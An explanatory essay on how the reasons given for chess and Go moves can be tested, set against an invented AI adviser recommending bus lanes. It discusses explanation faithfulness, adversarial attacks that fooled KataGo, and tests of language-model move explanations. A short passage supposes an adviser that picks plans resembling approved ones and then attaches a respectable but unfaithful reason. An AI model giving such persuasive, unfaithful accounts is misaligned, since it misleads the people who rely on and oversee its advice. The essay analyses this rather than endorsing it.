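# Checking the reasons for a plan: what games allow and what the real world does not

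## What would it mean to check the reason given for a move or a plan?

Computer programs recommend moves in board games, medical treatments, investments and public policies, and many can attach a written reason to the recommendation. The reason is a claim about the world, so in principle a reader can check it, though how easily depends on the subject. Chess and Go have fixed rules and definite results, and programs play both far better than any person. A reader who doubts the reason for a move can therefore try the move and see what follows, or consult a stronger program. Readers have no comparable way to check the reason for a company strategy, a public policy or a research programme before the decision, and may end up judging it by how convincing it sounds.

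In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) present QUEEN, a program they made by joining a chess engine's neural network to a language model. In one example, Black has a pawn one step from the far edge of the board, where it can become a queen, the strongest piece. QUEEN recommends promoting the pawn at once because White's best reply is to capture the new queen with the king, after which Black's king can capture a white rook.

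In the other case, which is invented, a city asks an AI adviser how to shorten rush-hour travel on its main road into the centre. The road has two lanes each way, and the average traveller, by car or by bus, takes 30 minutes. The adviser recommends turning one lane in each direction into a bus lane. It predicts that journey times will fall to 25 minutes within a year because drivers will switch to buses.

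Both recommendations have the form "do this, because that". Anyone who doubts the reason for the first can check it by setting up the pieces and playing the moves. The city can't check its reason this way, because building the lanes for an afternoon wouldn't show how people will commute next year.

### How a chess player can look for herself

Chess and Go are two-player games with no element of chance. The players take turns, both see the whole board, and the rules determine which moves are legal and who has won. In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, Parfenova (2026) chose chess for studying explanations because a researcher can observe everything on the board, list every legal move, and judge how good a move is without relying on the explanation.

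An engine is a program that chooses moves by searching continuations and scoring the positions they reach. Engines have worked this way since Claude Shannon described computer chess in 1950 (Press and Golubev, *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, 2026). Stockfish, the strongest chess engine at the time of that paper, scores millions of positions a second. A position's score is called its evaluation. Chess engines usually give it in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, so +50 means an advantage worth half a pawn.

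In a toy example of how search and scoring combine, an engine compares two moves, and the opponent has two replies to each. After move A, the replies lead to positions the engine scores at +300 and −200. After move B, they lead to +100 and +50. The opponent picks the reply with the lower score, so A is worth −200 and B is worth +50. The engine therefore plays B, even though A could lead to the highest score. Real engines apply the same rule many moves deep.

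An evaluation also translates into a chance of winning. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, use a formula from the chess website Lichess, in which *c* is the evaluation in centipawns:

$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.00368\,c}}$$

A level position gives 50%, and an extra pawn (*c* = 100) gives about 59%. QUEEN put Black's advantage after the promotion at 5.22 pawns, which comes to about 87%. Go has no pawns, so Go engines report a chance of winning or an expected lead in points.

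The main line is the sequence an engine expects if both sides play their best moves. In QUEEN's example, a pawn promotes, a king takes the queen, a king takes the rook, and White's king steps aside. Opponents can depart from the main line, and a strategy that works along it can fail elsewhere. Cui and colleagues illustrate this with noughts and crosses, where the second player follows a simple rule: win if possible, otherwise block, otherwise take the centre, then a corner, then a side. This rule draws against an opponent who opens in the centre but can lose to one who opens in a corner.

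A playout means playing a position forward, to the end or to a set depth, to see what follows from a move. The player who doubts the promotion can have an engine play both sides from that point and see whether the rook is captured. She can then put the pieces back, try the move she would have preferred, and compare the results, since the first playout has no effect on the second.

Nobody needs an engine's estimate for positions with only a few pieces left, because a database called a tablebase holds the exact result of each one. Programmers build it backwards from all the checkmates. They mark the positions from which a player can checkmate on the next move, then the positions from which a player can force one of those, and continue until they find no new wins or losses. The remaining positions are draws.

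Ground truth is the correct answer against which a researcher scores a claim, and an oracle is a source reliable enough for its answers to count as ground truth. A tablebase fully meets this definition, and researchers also treat engines as oracles by convention. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that engines are not formally optimal, but treat their moves and evaluations as ground truth because they are accurate enough. Bhaskar and colleagues add the condition that the engine must search long enough.

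For practical purposes, an engine can serve as an oracle for which of two moves is better and by how much. But an ordinary engine outputs only moves and numbers, so any explanation of why a move is better has to come from a person or a language model. For the bus lanes, there is no oracle even for which plan is better. The AI that drafted the plan is an adviser. It may well be right, but nobody can use its answers to score anyone's claims, including its own.

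### Three claims in one recommendation

The promotion and the bus lanes each come with three claims, and they need different evidence.

- The choice is good. Promoting the pawn is the best move, or close to it. The bus lanes leave the city better off than it would be without them.
- The stated reason is true of the situation. White's best reply really does cost a rook. Drivers really do switch to buses, and journeys get shorter on that account.
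- The stated reason is what led the system to make the choice. This is faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process.

Checking a reason usually means checking several smaller claims. In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Oh and colleagues (2026) break down a one-sentence comment on the chess move Qe4, which puts the queen on the square e4. According to the comment, the move brings the queen to the centre, attacks a bishop on b4 and prepares an invasion along the e-file, the column the queen stands on. Only the first part is true. The queen does not attack the bishop, and a pawn on e5 blocks the file. Yet the comment would sound fine to most people who know a little chess. Hebbar and colleagues mark a compound claim like this as wrong if any part of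 it is false. They also require checking any relation between the parts, such as one event causing another.

The bus-lane reason comes apart in the same way:

1. Buses run faster once they have their own lane.
2. Some drivers change to the bus because of it.
3. Enough of them change that the remaining cars fit into the remaining lane.
4. The average journey gets shorter, and the switching is what shortens it.

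Any of these claims can be false even when the ones before it are true. The last is a claim about cause, so timing with a stopwatch at the roadside is not enough to settle it.

A reason can also be true but irrelevant. Press and Golubev give the example "Black has a pawn on d6", which was correct in the positions where it came up but did little to explain why one side was better. The city's equivalent would be "the road already carries nine bus routes". Checking a reason therefore means checking both that it is accurate and that it bears on the result. Even in chess, a program cannot do all of this. Hebbar and colleagues separate facts that software can compute, such as which pieces attack which squares, from ideas about plans and coordination, which computation cannot fully settle.

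### How the claims come apart

Even if Qe4 is the best move on the board, the comment on it is still false. The comment also doesn't record how anyone found the move if a language model was given the move and only had to explain it, as in the task Hebbar and colleagues set.

The same can happen to the city. The lanes open and the average journey falls to 25 minutes, but hardly any drivers have switched to buses. Cars crawl along the one remaining lane, while the many people who already took the bus no longer sit in traffic, and their gain outweighs the drivers' loss. The adviser suggested bus lanes because they appear in most of the transport plans it learned from. The council is pleased and wrongly concludes that the lanes worked by getting drivers to switch. It will discover the mistake when it repeats the scheme on a road with few bus passengers and the average journey gets longer.

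A reason can also be true while the choice is bad. A chess move may win a knight, as stated in the comment, but allow checkmate two moves later. Philosophers call a consideration like the knight a pro tanto reason, meaning that it favours an action but other reasons can outweigh it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a joke that is funny, which is a reason to tell it, but will embarrass someone, which is a reason not to. In the city, drivers switch and journeys shorten, but delivery lorries can no longer stop and half the shops on the road close. If the adviser actually picked the plan because it was cheap to build, its stated reason was also unfaithful, even though it was true.

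An explanation can be faithful but false if it accurately reports the mistake behind a decision. Suppose a chess program mistakes a defended bishop for an undefended one, captures it and loses its queen. The explanation "the bishop was undefended" is false, but it gives the program's actual reason for the move. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a language model can likewise give a wrong answer with a faithful account of how it got there. The adviser, for example, might faithfully report a calculation that relied on a survey from another city, where most drivers live beside a bus stop. That explanation would be useful because a reader who knows both cities could find the error. For a related reason, Jacovi and Goldberg insist that tests of faithfulness should not use correct answers as their standard, because people need to be able to interpret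 a system's wrong outputs as much as its right ones.

Faithfulness still matters when the choice is good and the reason given is true, though it is less obvious why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a Chancellor, the minister in charge of taxes, who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. A good reason for the tax is that it will reduce child obesity. A corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. Philosophers call the first a normative reason, one that favours the act, and the second a motivating reason, the one she acted on. The tax helps children just as much either way, but her motive will affect her next decision, and someone who believed her speech about obesity would predict that decision wrongly.

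The same problem can arise even if an AI adviser has nothing like a motive. If its training rewarded plans that councils approved, it may produce a plan that resembles those and then add a respectable reason. The bus lanes might be excellent, but the council would still be mistaken about what to expect from the adviser next time.

Faithfulness is the hardest of the three claims to establish, even in chess. Stockfish chooses a move by scoring millions of positions, and a remark about the king's safety cannot reproduce that process, even if the remark is true. Press and Golubev state that their test of explanations does not measure whether an explanation reproduces the engine's internal reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation approximates the process and so loses information, and they would rather ask how faithful it is than whether it is faithful. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding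 of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes this as an open problem, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly and the indirect measures rest on different assumptions. People may also have little direct access to the processes behind their own judgements, according to work in cognitive science that Wang (2026) cites in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*.

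How convincing an explanation sounds, which Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility, is a separate property from all of these. They describe a system in which one component makes the decision and another, trained on explanations written by people, supplies the text. The text will tend to sound right, but nothing ties it to the decision. Wang calls a similar arrangement a "predictor followed by a persuasive narrator" and proposes crediting a system with only the strongest claim its evidence supports. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) says that any check must at least be able to refute the explanation. Finding a paragraph sensible hardly meets that condition, because a competent writer can produce a sensible paragraph for a bad plan too.

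### When the explanation is most of what a person has

Someone who takes advice from a less able assistant can check it by redoing the work. If the adviser is about as able as she is, she can at least treat disagreement as a warning. Once the adviser is clearly more capable, her disagreement is weak evidence that it has made a mistake, since she is more likely to be the one who is wrong. Chess players have faced this problem for years. In an interview that Cui and colleagues cite, the former world champion Viswanathan Anand said that people can still disagree with engines but have lost the ability to explain why. A chess player in that position can still test the move with a playout. A councillor deciding on the bus-lane plan has only the adviser's explanation and whatever her officials can add before she votes on Thursday.

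*Automation Without Understanding* (2026) argues that institutions have already begun to delegate judgement to systems whose reasoning they cannot fully examine. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads the explanation beside it, and believes it shows how the program reached that prediction. They write that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge acts on it with legal consequences.

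Chess players can do well by copying engine moves they do not understand, because the engine has earned its reputation over a vast number of games with known results. It is hard for an adviser on bus corridors to build such a record, since a city builds only a handful in a decade and never sees what each road would have been like without one. Copying also works best while the engine is still there to supply the next move. When the opponent leaves the main line and the engine is off, the player needs to know what the last move was for. The council will be in that position when fuel prices drop or a bus company raises its fares, and it has to decide whether to keep the lanes. If the plan works because drivers switch to buses, the council can judge it by how many have switched. If the gain came from people who already rode the bus, that count will mislead the council, and it may remove lanes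 that were working.

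## How can a chess or Go program test a stated reason?

A chess position with three pieces is enough to show the method. White has a king on e5 and a pawn on e4, and Black has a king on e7 (letters name the columns, and numbers name the rows, counted from White's side). It is Black's turn. White wins if the pawn can safely promote on the eighth row. Otherwise, the game is a draw.

The two kings face each other with one empty square between them. A king may not step next to the enemy king, so the player to move must give way. Chess players say the other player has the opposition. A commentator might write, "White wins because he has the opposition."

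A program can search the position, play it forward, change the fact the stated reason depends on, and look up the result in a tablebase.

### Searching the move and playing it forward

Black has five legal moves, and a search finds a winning answer to each, so the comment's verdict is right. Suppose Black moves the king to d7 (Kd7). White then has five legal moves, all with the king. Kf6, Kf5 and Kd5 keep the win, while Kd4 and Kf4 let Black draw. A comment that called Kf6 the only winning move would be false. "It keeps the win" is a reason to prefer Kf6 to Kd4, but not to Kf5, which also wins.

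Press and Golubev build this comparison into their test by asking why one move is better than a particular alternative. They choose positions where the best move scores between +75 and +125 centipawns and the alternative scores at least 75 centipawns lower.

A playout then shows how the win happens. One line is 1...Kd7 2.Kf6 Ke8 3.Ke6 Kd8 4.Kf7 Kd7 5.e5 Kd8 6.e6 Kc7 7.e7, and the pawn becomes a queen on the next move. (The three dots mean that Black moves first, and a square without a K is a pawn move.) Black's king had to step aside at the start, and White's king went around it.

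When more pieces are on the board, the benefit named in a reason may take several moves to appear, and it may appear in one line of play by accident. Press and Golubev have Stockfish play at least three moves for each side, once after the best move and once after its rival, stopping when neither king is in check and no piece is about to be captured. From there they branch into several good continuations until they have 12 positions that follow from each move. A short program then checks whether the feature named in the explanation, such as a trapped piece, appears after the best move and not after its rival.

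### Changing the one fact the reason names

The two sets of positions may still differ in some way unrelated to who is winning. A counterfactual test deals with this by changing only the fact named in the reason and evaluating the position again. If the result stays the same, it did not depend on that fact.

In the three-piece position, White has the opposition only because it is Black's turn, so the tester gives White the move instead. Play might go 1.Kd5 Kd7 2.e5 Ke7 3.e6 Ke8 4.Kd6 Kd8 5.e7+ Ke8. White must then either abandon the pawn or play 6.Ke6, which draws because Black has no legal move and is not in check. White's other first moves don't win either. Taking away the opposition turned a win into a draw, so the commentator's reason holds.

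If all three pieces start one row further up the board, White's king is on e6, the pawn on e5 and Black's king on e8. With Black to move, White has the opposition as before and wins: 1...Kd8 2.Kf7 Kd7 3.e6+ Kd8 4.e7+, followed by a new queen. The line after 1...Kf8 is the mirror image. But White also wins if he moves first, with 1.Kd6 Kd8 2.e6 Ke8 3.e7 Kf7 4.Kd7. Black has the opposition after 1...Kd8 in this line but still loses.

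| Position | Black to move | White to move |
|---|---|---|
| White king e5, pawn e4; Black king e7 | White wins | Draw |
| White king e6, pawn e5; Black king e8 | White wins | White wins |

The comment "White wins because he has the opposition" therefore fails in the second position, even though White wins and, with Black to move, has the opposition. Someone who checked only those two facts would have accepted the comment. A better reason is that White's king has reached the sixth row in front of its pawn.

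With White to move, shifting the pieces back down a row turns the win into a draw, as it should if that reason is right, but with Black to move, White wins in either row. A tester who started from the second position with Black to move and changed one fact at a time would reject both the opposition and the sixth row as reasons, because either is enough for White to win. Philosophers call this overdetermination. The draw appears only when the tester removes both advantages, so a test of single changes can reject a reason that helps explain the win.

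Because only three pieces are on the board, a tester can look up all four results in a tablebase instead of trusting the lines above. The tester can also use it to check the general rule that a king on the sixth row directly in front of its pawn, facing a king on the eighth, wins on every column except the two at the edges, where Black's king can shelter in the corner. The tablebase contains only results, so the tester still has to decide which positions to look up.

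Changing one fact and nothing else is harder with more pieces on the board. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, tried this on a position from a game between Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, an engine built around a large neural network. Leela, playing Black, pushed a pawn to b4 and trapped a white rook on b3. Monroe and Chalmers' own network, which rates moves without searching, gave this push a probability of 37%, the highest of any move, and estimated Black's chance of winning at 40.3%.

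They then removed White's pawn from b2, so that the push no longer trapped the rook. The probability of the push fell to 4.76%, and Black's chance of winning fell to 17.1%. Losing a pawn would normally hurt White, so Black's chance probably fell because the trap was gone. The result is also some evidence of faithfulness, because the network's choice of move changed when the push no longer trapped the rook. This evidence is weaker than that from the test with the kings, because removing a pawn also opens lines and changes what other pieces can do.

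Press and Golubev test a stated reason without editing the board. They follow a good continuation most of the way, then have the side with the advantage play a weaker move that gives the advantage up. If the feature named in the explanation is still there afterwards, it can't be what gave that side its advantage. Their paper's example of a true but unhelpful reason, "Black has a pawn on d6", failed this test.

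### What the checks cost

Few positions are simple enough to solve completely. A tester can instead estimate the chance of winning by running many playouts and counting the wins. If the true win rate is *p* and there are *n* independent playouts, the standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 10,000 playouts at *p* = 0.5, the standard error is 0.005, or half a percentage point. For 1,000 playouts it is 1.6 points, and doubling that gives the usual 95% margin of about three points. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports the same margin for a card-game program over 1,000 games.

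Comparing two moves takes more playouts than evaluating one, because both estimates contain errors. If the moves' win rates differ by one percentage point, it takes about 20,000 playouts of each for the gap to equal two standard errors. The playouts must also vary, since two engines that always choose the same moves will keep repeating the same game.

More playouts reduce the effect of chance, but they don't correct a mistake that the players share. For example, the project behind KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, rates its networks on about two million games, so chance has little effect on the ratings. The project still warns that the ratings may be slightly inflated, because the networks have only played each other.

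Proving a forced win, by contrast, means covering every reply the opponent could make. With 35 replies at each of five turns, there are 35⁵, or about 52 million, lines to check. With 20 legal moves per position, the rough average Monroe and Chalmers use, the total falls to 3.2 million. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives a speed of five million positions a second for Stockfish 14. At that speed, an engine could examine the final positions of all 52 million lines in about ten seconds, while a person checking one line a minute without sleeping would need about a hundred years.

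The three-piece example is easy to check by hand because Black never has more than a few replies. In most positions a person has to rely on the engine, so it matters when the engine is wrong.

### Errors that more search removes

An engine may miss a win or a threat that lies just beyond the depth it searched. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which compares language models' evaluations with Stockfish's, contains a position in which Black is in check and has one legal move. Searching to depth 12, or roughly 12 turns, Stockfish rated Black 6.37 pawns ahead. At depth 18, it found a forced checkmate in eight moves.

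Two of the language models had given scores that amount to checkmate. These looked like errors when checked against the shallower search, but the deeper search confirmed them. If a commentator had written "Black can force mate", that claim would also have looked wrong until the deeper search was run.

Better scoring of positions removes other errors. *Neural Networks for Chess* re-examines two positions that Stockfish 8 misjudged in the match it lost to AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing itself. Stockfish 12, the first version to score positions with a neural network, corrected both errors. Stockfish 14 gave the same assessment as Stockfish 12 of the position the book describes as completely level.

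KataGo's opening books for the small 9×9 Go board record its evaluations of millions of positions, and the 2026 edition is about 70% larger than the one before. The *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* reports that some evaluations deep in the books flipped from winning to losing, though its author knows of no major opening line that did. To find out why two editions disagree, the update suggests taking Black's moves from the edition that rates Black's chances higher and White's moves from the other, until the tactic behind the disagreement appears on the board. A player can then examine that tactic as a concrete reason for the difference between the two evaluations.

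Patterns that seldom arise in a network's training games are harder for it to judge. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) studies programs that try to prove whether a group of stones can survive. In a problem with two rare patterns, the network guiding the search gave contradictory values to related positions, and the search had to correct them. Reusing results across positions that shared a pattern made the solver about 11 times faster. Such contradictions are useful warnings even when nobody knows the right answer, and *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) looks for them in chess engines.

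### Blocked positions

Chess engines fail on some positions because neither side can make progress. In one test position from *Diversifying AI* (2023), Black has five rooks and a bishop, while White has only a king and pawns. The pawns form a wall across the board and Black's own bishop blocks the rooks, so the game is a draw.

"Black is winning because he is five rooks ahead" cites a true fact, and an engine that counts pieces may well rate Black as winning too. If that rating is wrong, searching further does little to correct it, because Black is still five rooks ahead at the end of every line of play.

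The same thing happened in a real game between Leela and Stockfish. Leela was losing but built a fortress, an arrangement of pieces that the stronger side cannot break into. Monroe and Chalmers report that Stockfish scored one position at +7 in its own favour after searching 11 billion positions, and that its score stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves. The game ended in a draw. Without searching, their network estimated the chance of a draw at 76.3% and gave a probability of 92.8% to the only move that held the position. A second engine of a different design was more useful here than a longer search by the first. Playing the position out to the end of the game would also have exposed the error, since the rules determine whether a game is drawn, regardless of anyone's evaluation.

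### Attacks on Go programs

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, and capture enemy stones by surrounding them completely. Much of the skill is judging which groups of stones are safe. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that the Go program KataGo could badly misjudge whether a group was safe.

Researchers trained an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and this estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

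The attacker loses to amateurs, yet it won 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned its strategy from the game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

Suppose KataGo's verdict comes with the reason "White wins because the large group in the centre is safe", but KataGo has missed a way to capture that group. Asking KataGo to evaluate the position again would confirm the reason. A playout with KataGo on both sides might confirm it too, because the copy playing Black could miss the same capture. Ten thousand such playouts could still give the wrong answer, despite a tiny standard error. A weak player who knows the trick could refute the reason by capturing the group.

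More search helps KataGo resist attack, but not enough. Search is measured here in visits, the steps of search KataGo makes before each move. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits. With ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of its games to the original attacker. That figure comes from 50 games, so the margin of error is about 13 points either way, but even a loss rate of about 59% would be terrible for a superhuman program.

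KataGo's developers then started a small share of its training games from positions with these rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but attackers trained against the new networks succeeded again. Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they built a new Go program on a transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's design caused the weakness.

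| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo trained on rings, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo trained on rings, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo trained on rings, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program built on a transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

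The 27% comes from *Adversarial policies in Go*, the website that accompanies this research. Every attack in the table exploits some form of the ring, and Tseng and colleagues describe the variations as easy for people to handle. They also found a different kind of attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot legally recapture. This attack won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits but did much worse against deeper search.

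*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports a network that evaluates rings much more accurately by combining information from across the board. The KataGo project has also adopted stronger networks since the attacks in the table, most recently in April 2026, so those win rates do not describe the current program. But greater strength in ordinary games is weak evidence that the problem is gone, because the 2022 version was already far stronger than any person.

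The attacks suggest that training an opponent to prove the verdict wrong is a harsher test of a reason than a second opinion. This takes a lot of computing power. Wang and colleagues' attacker took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on one graphics processor. Failing to find an attack also proves little, since Go players had used KataGo for years before anyone found this one.

### The best move in theory and the best against a person

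An engine normally evaluates a position as if both sides play about as well as it does. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human Go player, beat KataGo 2–1, starting each game with two extra stones. 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports that he began the deciding game with a 99% chance of winning. If 99% had been his true chance in each game, he would have had only a 3% chance of losing at least one.

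Shin chose his moves with KataGo in mind. In the second game he played a long standard opening sequence to reduce the open space on the board, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). That left KataGo less room to catch up.

Chess engines can give much larger handicaps. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), Leela played 31 games without one of its rooks against players who ranged from strong club level to International Master. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. The statement "Black is winning because he has an extra rook" would pass an engine's counterfactual test, since putting White's rook back makes the game roughly level, but it would have been wrong as a forecast for most of these games. Every player who beat Leela had an accuracy score of at least 97%, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with scores above 90%.

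The meaning of an evaluation also depends on who is playing. Monroe and Chalmers equate a score of +3 with a chance of winning above 99%. The Lichess formula, which comes from games between people, gives 75% for the same score.

Leela's handicap version deliberately plays moves that a strong engine could punish. In an example from Lichess, it retreats a knight to avoid an exchange, which worsens its position but keeps the game complicated for a human opponent. Sadler, a grandmaster who writes about engines, says that finding the best moves matters much less in handicap games than creating and maintaining tension. Stockfish could confirm that the retreat is inferior but could not test the reason for it, because that reason is a claim about the mistakes people make.

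A playout can test that reason if the opponent plays like a person. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes training Leela on handicap games against an engine that imitates strong human players. The resulting version started a knight down against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman and won 14 of 18 games, with two draws.

Deeper search can even make matters worse here. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who admits to being unsure of the facts, says that an earlier version of the handicap program played worse when it searched beyond about 1,000 playouts. By this account, the program rejected its own best ideas because it found refutations that its human opponents would probably have missed.

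## How good are explanations of game moves when they are tested?

Teachers of chess and Go explained moves for centuries before any program could check their explanations, and much of what they taught has held up. For example, tablebases confirmed the rule in chess books about a king on the sixth row in front of its pawn. Other explanations were wrong for generations without anyone noticing.

### Explanations from before engines

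In 1851 the chess writers Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a position in which a king and two bishops face a king and a knight. They judged it a draw because the defender can keep the king and knight together near a corner, where the bishops have trouble dislodging them. Players knew the bishops could eventually break up this fortress, but they still considered the ending drawn because they thought the defender could rebuild it in another corner.

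This view lasted more than a hundred years. In 1983 the computer scientist Ken Thompson built the tablebase for the ending and found that the bishops win from almost every position, though capturing the knight can take 66 moves.

The old explanation made three claims: the defender can build the fortress, the bishops can break it, and the defender can then rebuild it elsewhere. Only the last is false, but the verdict depended on it. Refuting it by hand would have required finding a win dozens of moves long. A reader in 1950 could not have spotted the false claim from the wording, because it sounded as reasonable as the other two.

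The explanation was still decent advice for a defender. A player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, so the longest of these wins can't be forced in an ordinary game.

Textbooks correctly taught that a queen beats a rook, but they misjudged the defence by advising the defender to keep the king and rook together. In the late 1970s Thompson had his tablebase defend this ending against the grandmaster Walter Browne. Browne knew that the queen wins and roughly why, but the tablebase often moved the rook far from the king, and he failed to win within 50 moves. After studying the ending, he won a second attempt with no moves to spare.

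These cases are famous because the experts were wrong, so they don't show how often older explanations fail.

The best-known case in Go is a move that AlphaGo, a program made by Google DeepMind, played in March 2016 during a five-game match against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's. Players had learned to avoid this because it lets the opponent take solid territory along the fourth line. Michael Redmond, a commentator and professional of the highest rank, could not tell whether the move was good or bad. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo the year before, found it strange at first and then beautiful.

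AlphaGo's team put the chance of a human playing the move at one in 10,000. This figure only measures how unusual the move was, though it is often repeated as if it measured brilliance. A terrible move could have the same figure. AlphaGo's victory is also weak evidence that the move was good, because the game lasted more than 200 moves.

Ten years later, Press and Golubev compared move 37 with KataGo's three highest-ranked alternatives, following each for eight turns. They found three properties of the board that held after move 37 but not after the others. Their program had already learned these properties from other games, so nobody invented them to fit this one. But Press and Golubev picked these three properties from a longer list and followed only one continuation per move, so the properties may fit move 37 partly by coincidence.

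### Do the reasons hold in new positions?

Press and Golubev also use the continuations they generate with Stockfish to score each reason. They ask a language model for a yes-or-no property of a position, written as a short program. The model sees four positions from each side of the comparison, and the program then runs on 24 new ones. The property should be true in the eight that keep the best move's advantage, and false in the eight that follow the weaker move and the eight where the player later gives the advantage away.

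The score is the lowest success rate among these three groups. A property that is right on seven of eight positions in one group, six of eight in another and two of eight in the third scores 25%.

Eight language models were tested on 100 positions from master games. When asked directly, the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored only 17.3%, and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 3.1%. In one position, Fable 5's proposed explanation was that White's queen is on d1 and Black's is on a5. This was true in the four good examples and false in the four bad ones, but it scored zero because it stayed true after White had thrown the advantage away.

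The paper's own method, BinProp, checks properties against an engine before using them. A language model proposes 100 properties, one at a time. A program tests each on 200,000 positions that Stockfish has scored, half of them clearly good for the player to move and half clearly bad. BinProp keeps a property only if it is more common in the good positions than in the bad ones by over one percentage point, and drops near-duplicates. For example, the property "the player to move is ahead in material" holds in 61.5% of the good positions and 5.5% of the bad ones. To explain a particular move, BinProp picks the remaining properties that best fit the eight examples.

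Fable 5's score rose to 29.6% with this method, the highest of any model, and the average gain across the eight models was about 16 points. Fable 5 improved from 15.9% to 31.4% in Go but fell from 35.5% to 24.1% in draughts.

If a coin toss decided whether a property was true of each position, the property would score about 35% on average, since the worst of three groups of eight tosses has just under three right on average. That is higher than BinProp's best result in chess, 29.6%, but it doesn't make coin tosses better explanations. A real feature of the board tends to stay the same across similar positions, so a bad one can fail an entire group and score zero, which almost never happens with coin tosses. Still, 29.6% should not be read as the share of explanations that are correct, and it is far below the 87.5% that a few individual properties reached.

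There is better evidence that the score measures something real. Press and Golubev built simple position evaluators from sets of ten properties each. Evaluators built from higher-scoring sets agreed more often with Stockfish about which of two continuations was better (a correlation of 0.66). But Stockfish supplied the answers for both measurements, so neither would reveal its errors, such as those it makes in blocked positions.

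Some of the successful properties also explain less than you would expect from their scores. One property from Fable 5 is true if the player has a winning capture, pressure on a weak pawn, an advanced passed pawn, or an attack on the king, with some further conditions. It can therefore be true in many winning positions for different reasons, so a student who hears only that White "has a concrete target" still has to find the target.

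The score is also for the program, not the English sentence a player would read. BinProp writes that sentence afterwards and checks only claims that software can verify, such as where the pieces stand. In a separate test, Press and Golubev took explanations that four models had written without BinProp and had another model translate them into code. The translated explanations scored between 4% and 11%.

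Fifteen titled players, from National Master to International Master, compared explanations from BinProp and direct prompting. For each question, they saw two positions and one explanation from each method, and chose the one that better explained why one position was better. They chose BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 answers, but the 95% confidence interval, 48.5% to 70.9%, includes 50%, which would mean no preference. On questions where all the players agreed, they chose BinProp's in 74.6% of answers, but there were only 71 such answers, and that interval also includes 50%.

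Two players who saw the same pair of explanations agreed 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. So even strong players often disagree about which explanation of a chess position is better when they judge by reading. People would probably do no better with plans, where no engine can settle the disagreement.

### Does a description help someone play?

Browne's trouble with the queen and rook is a reason to judge an explanation by whether a player can use it. Cui and colleagues gave 30 university students 30 puzzles from a children's book on chess tactics. Each student tried ten without help, ten with the book's solution, and ten with a description by o3, an OpenAI language model released in 2025. o3 was given the engine's best moves and the engine's answers to several replies, so it only had to put them into words. The researchers then converted the engine's evaluation of the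 final position into a chance of winning.

Every puzzle was scored in two ways. One method followed only the main line. The other considered up to three strong replies each time the opponent moved, and continued with the one the solver handled worst. o3 also attempted the puzzles.

| Help given | Students, main line | Students, three replies | o3, main line | o3, three replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
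| None | 45.2% | 43.7% | 48.0% | 38.7% |
| Book's solution | 57.3% | 53.1% | 64.6% | 58.8% |
| o3's description | 60.4% | 51.3% | 72.2% | 61.9% |
| Best possible | 72.2% | 72.2% | 72.2% | 72.2% |

On the main line, o3's descriptions raised the students' score by 15.2 points, against 12.1 for the book. With three replies, the gain from o3's descriptions halved to 7.6 points, while the book's fell only to 9.4. The gap between these last two gains is small compared with the standard deviation of the students' scores, about 12 points, so this doesn't establish that the book is better. But testing only the main line would have made o3's descriptions look better than they are.

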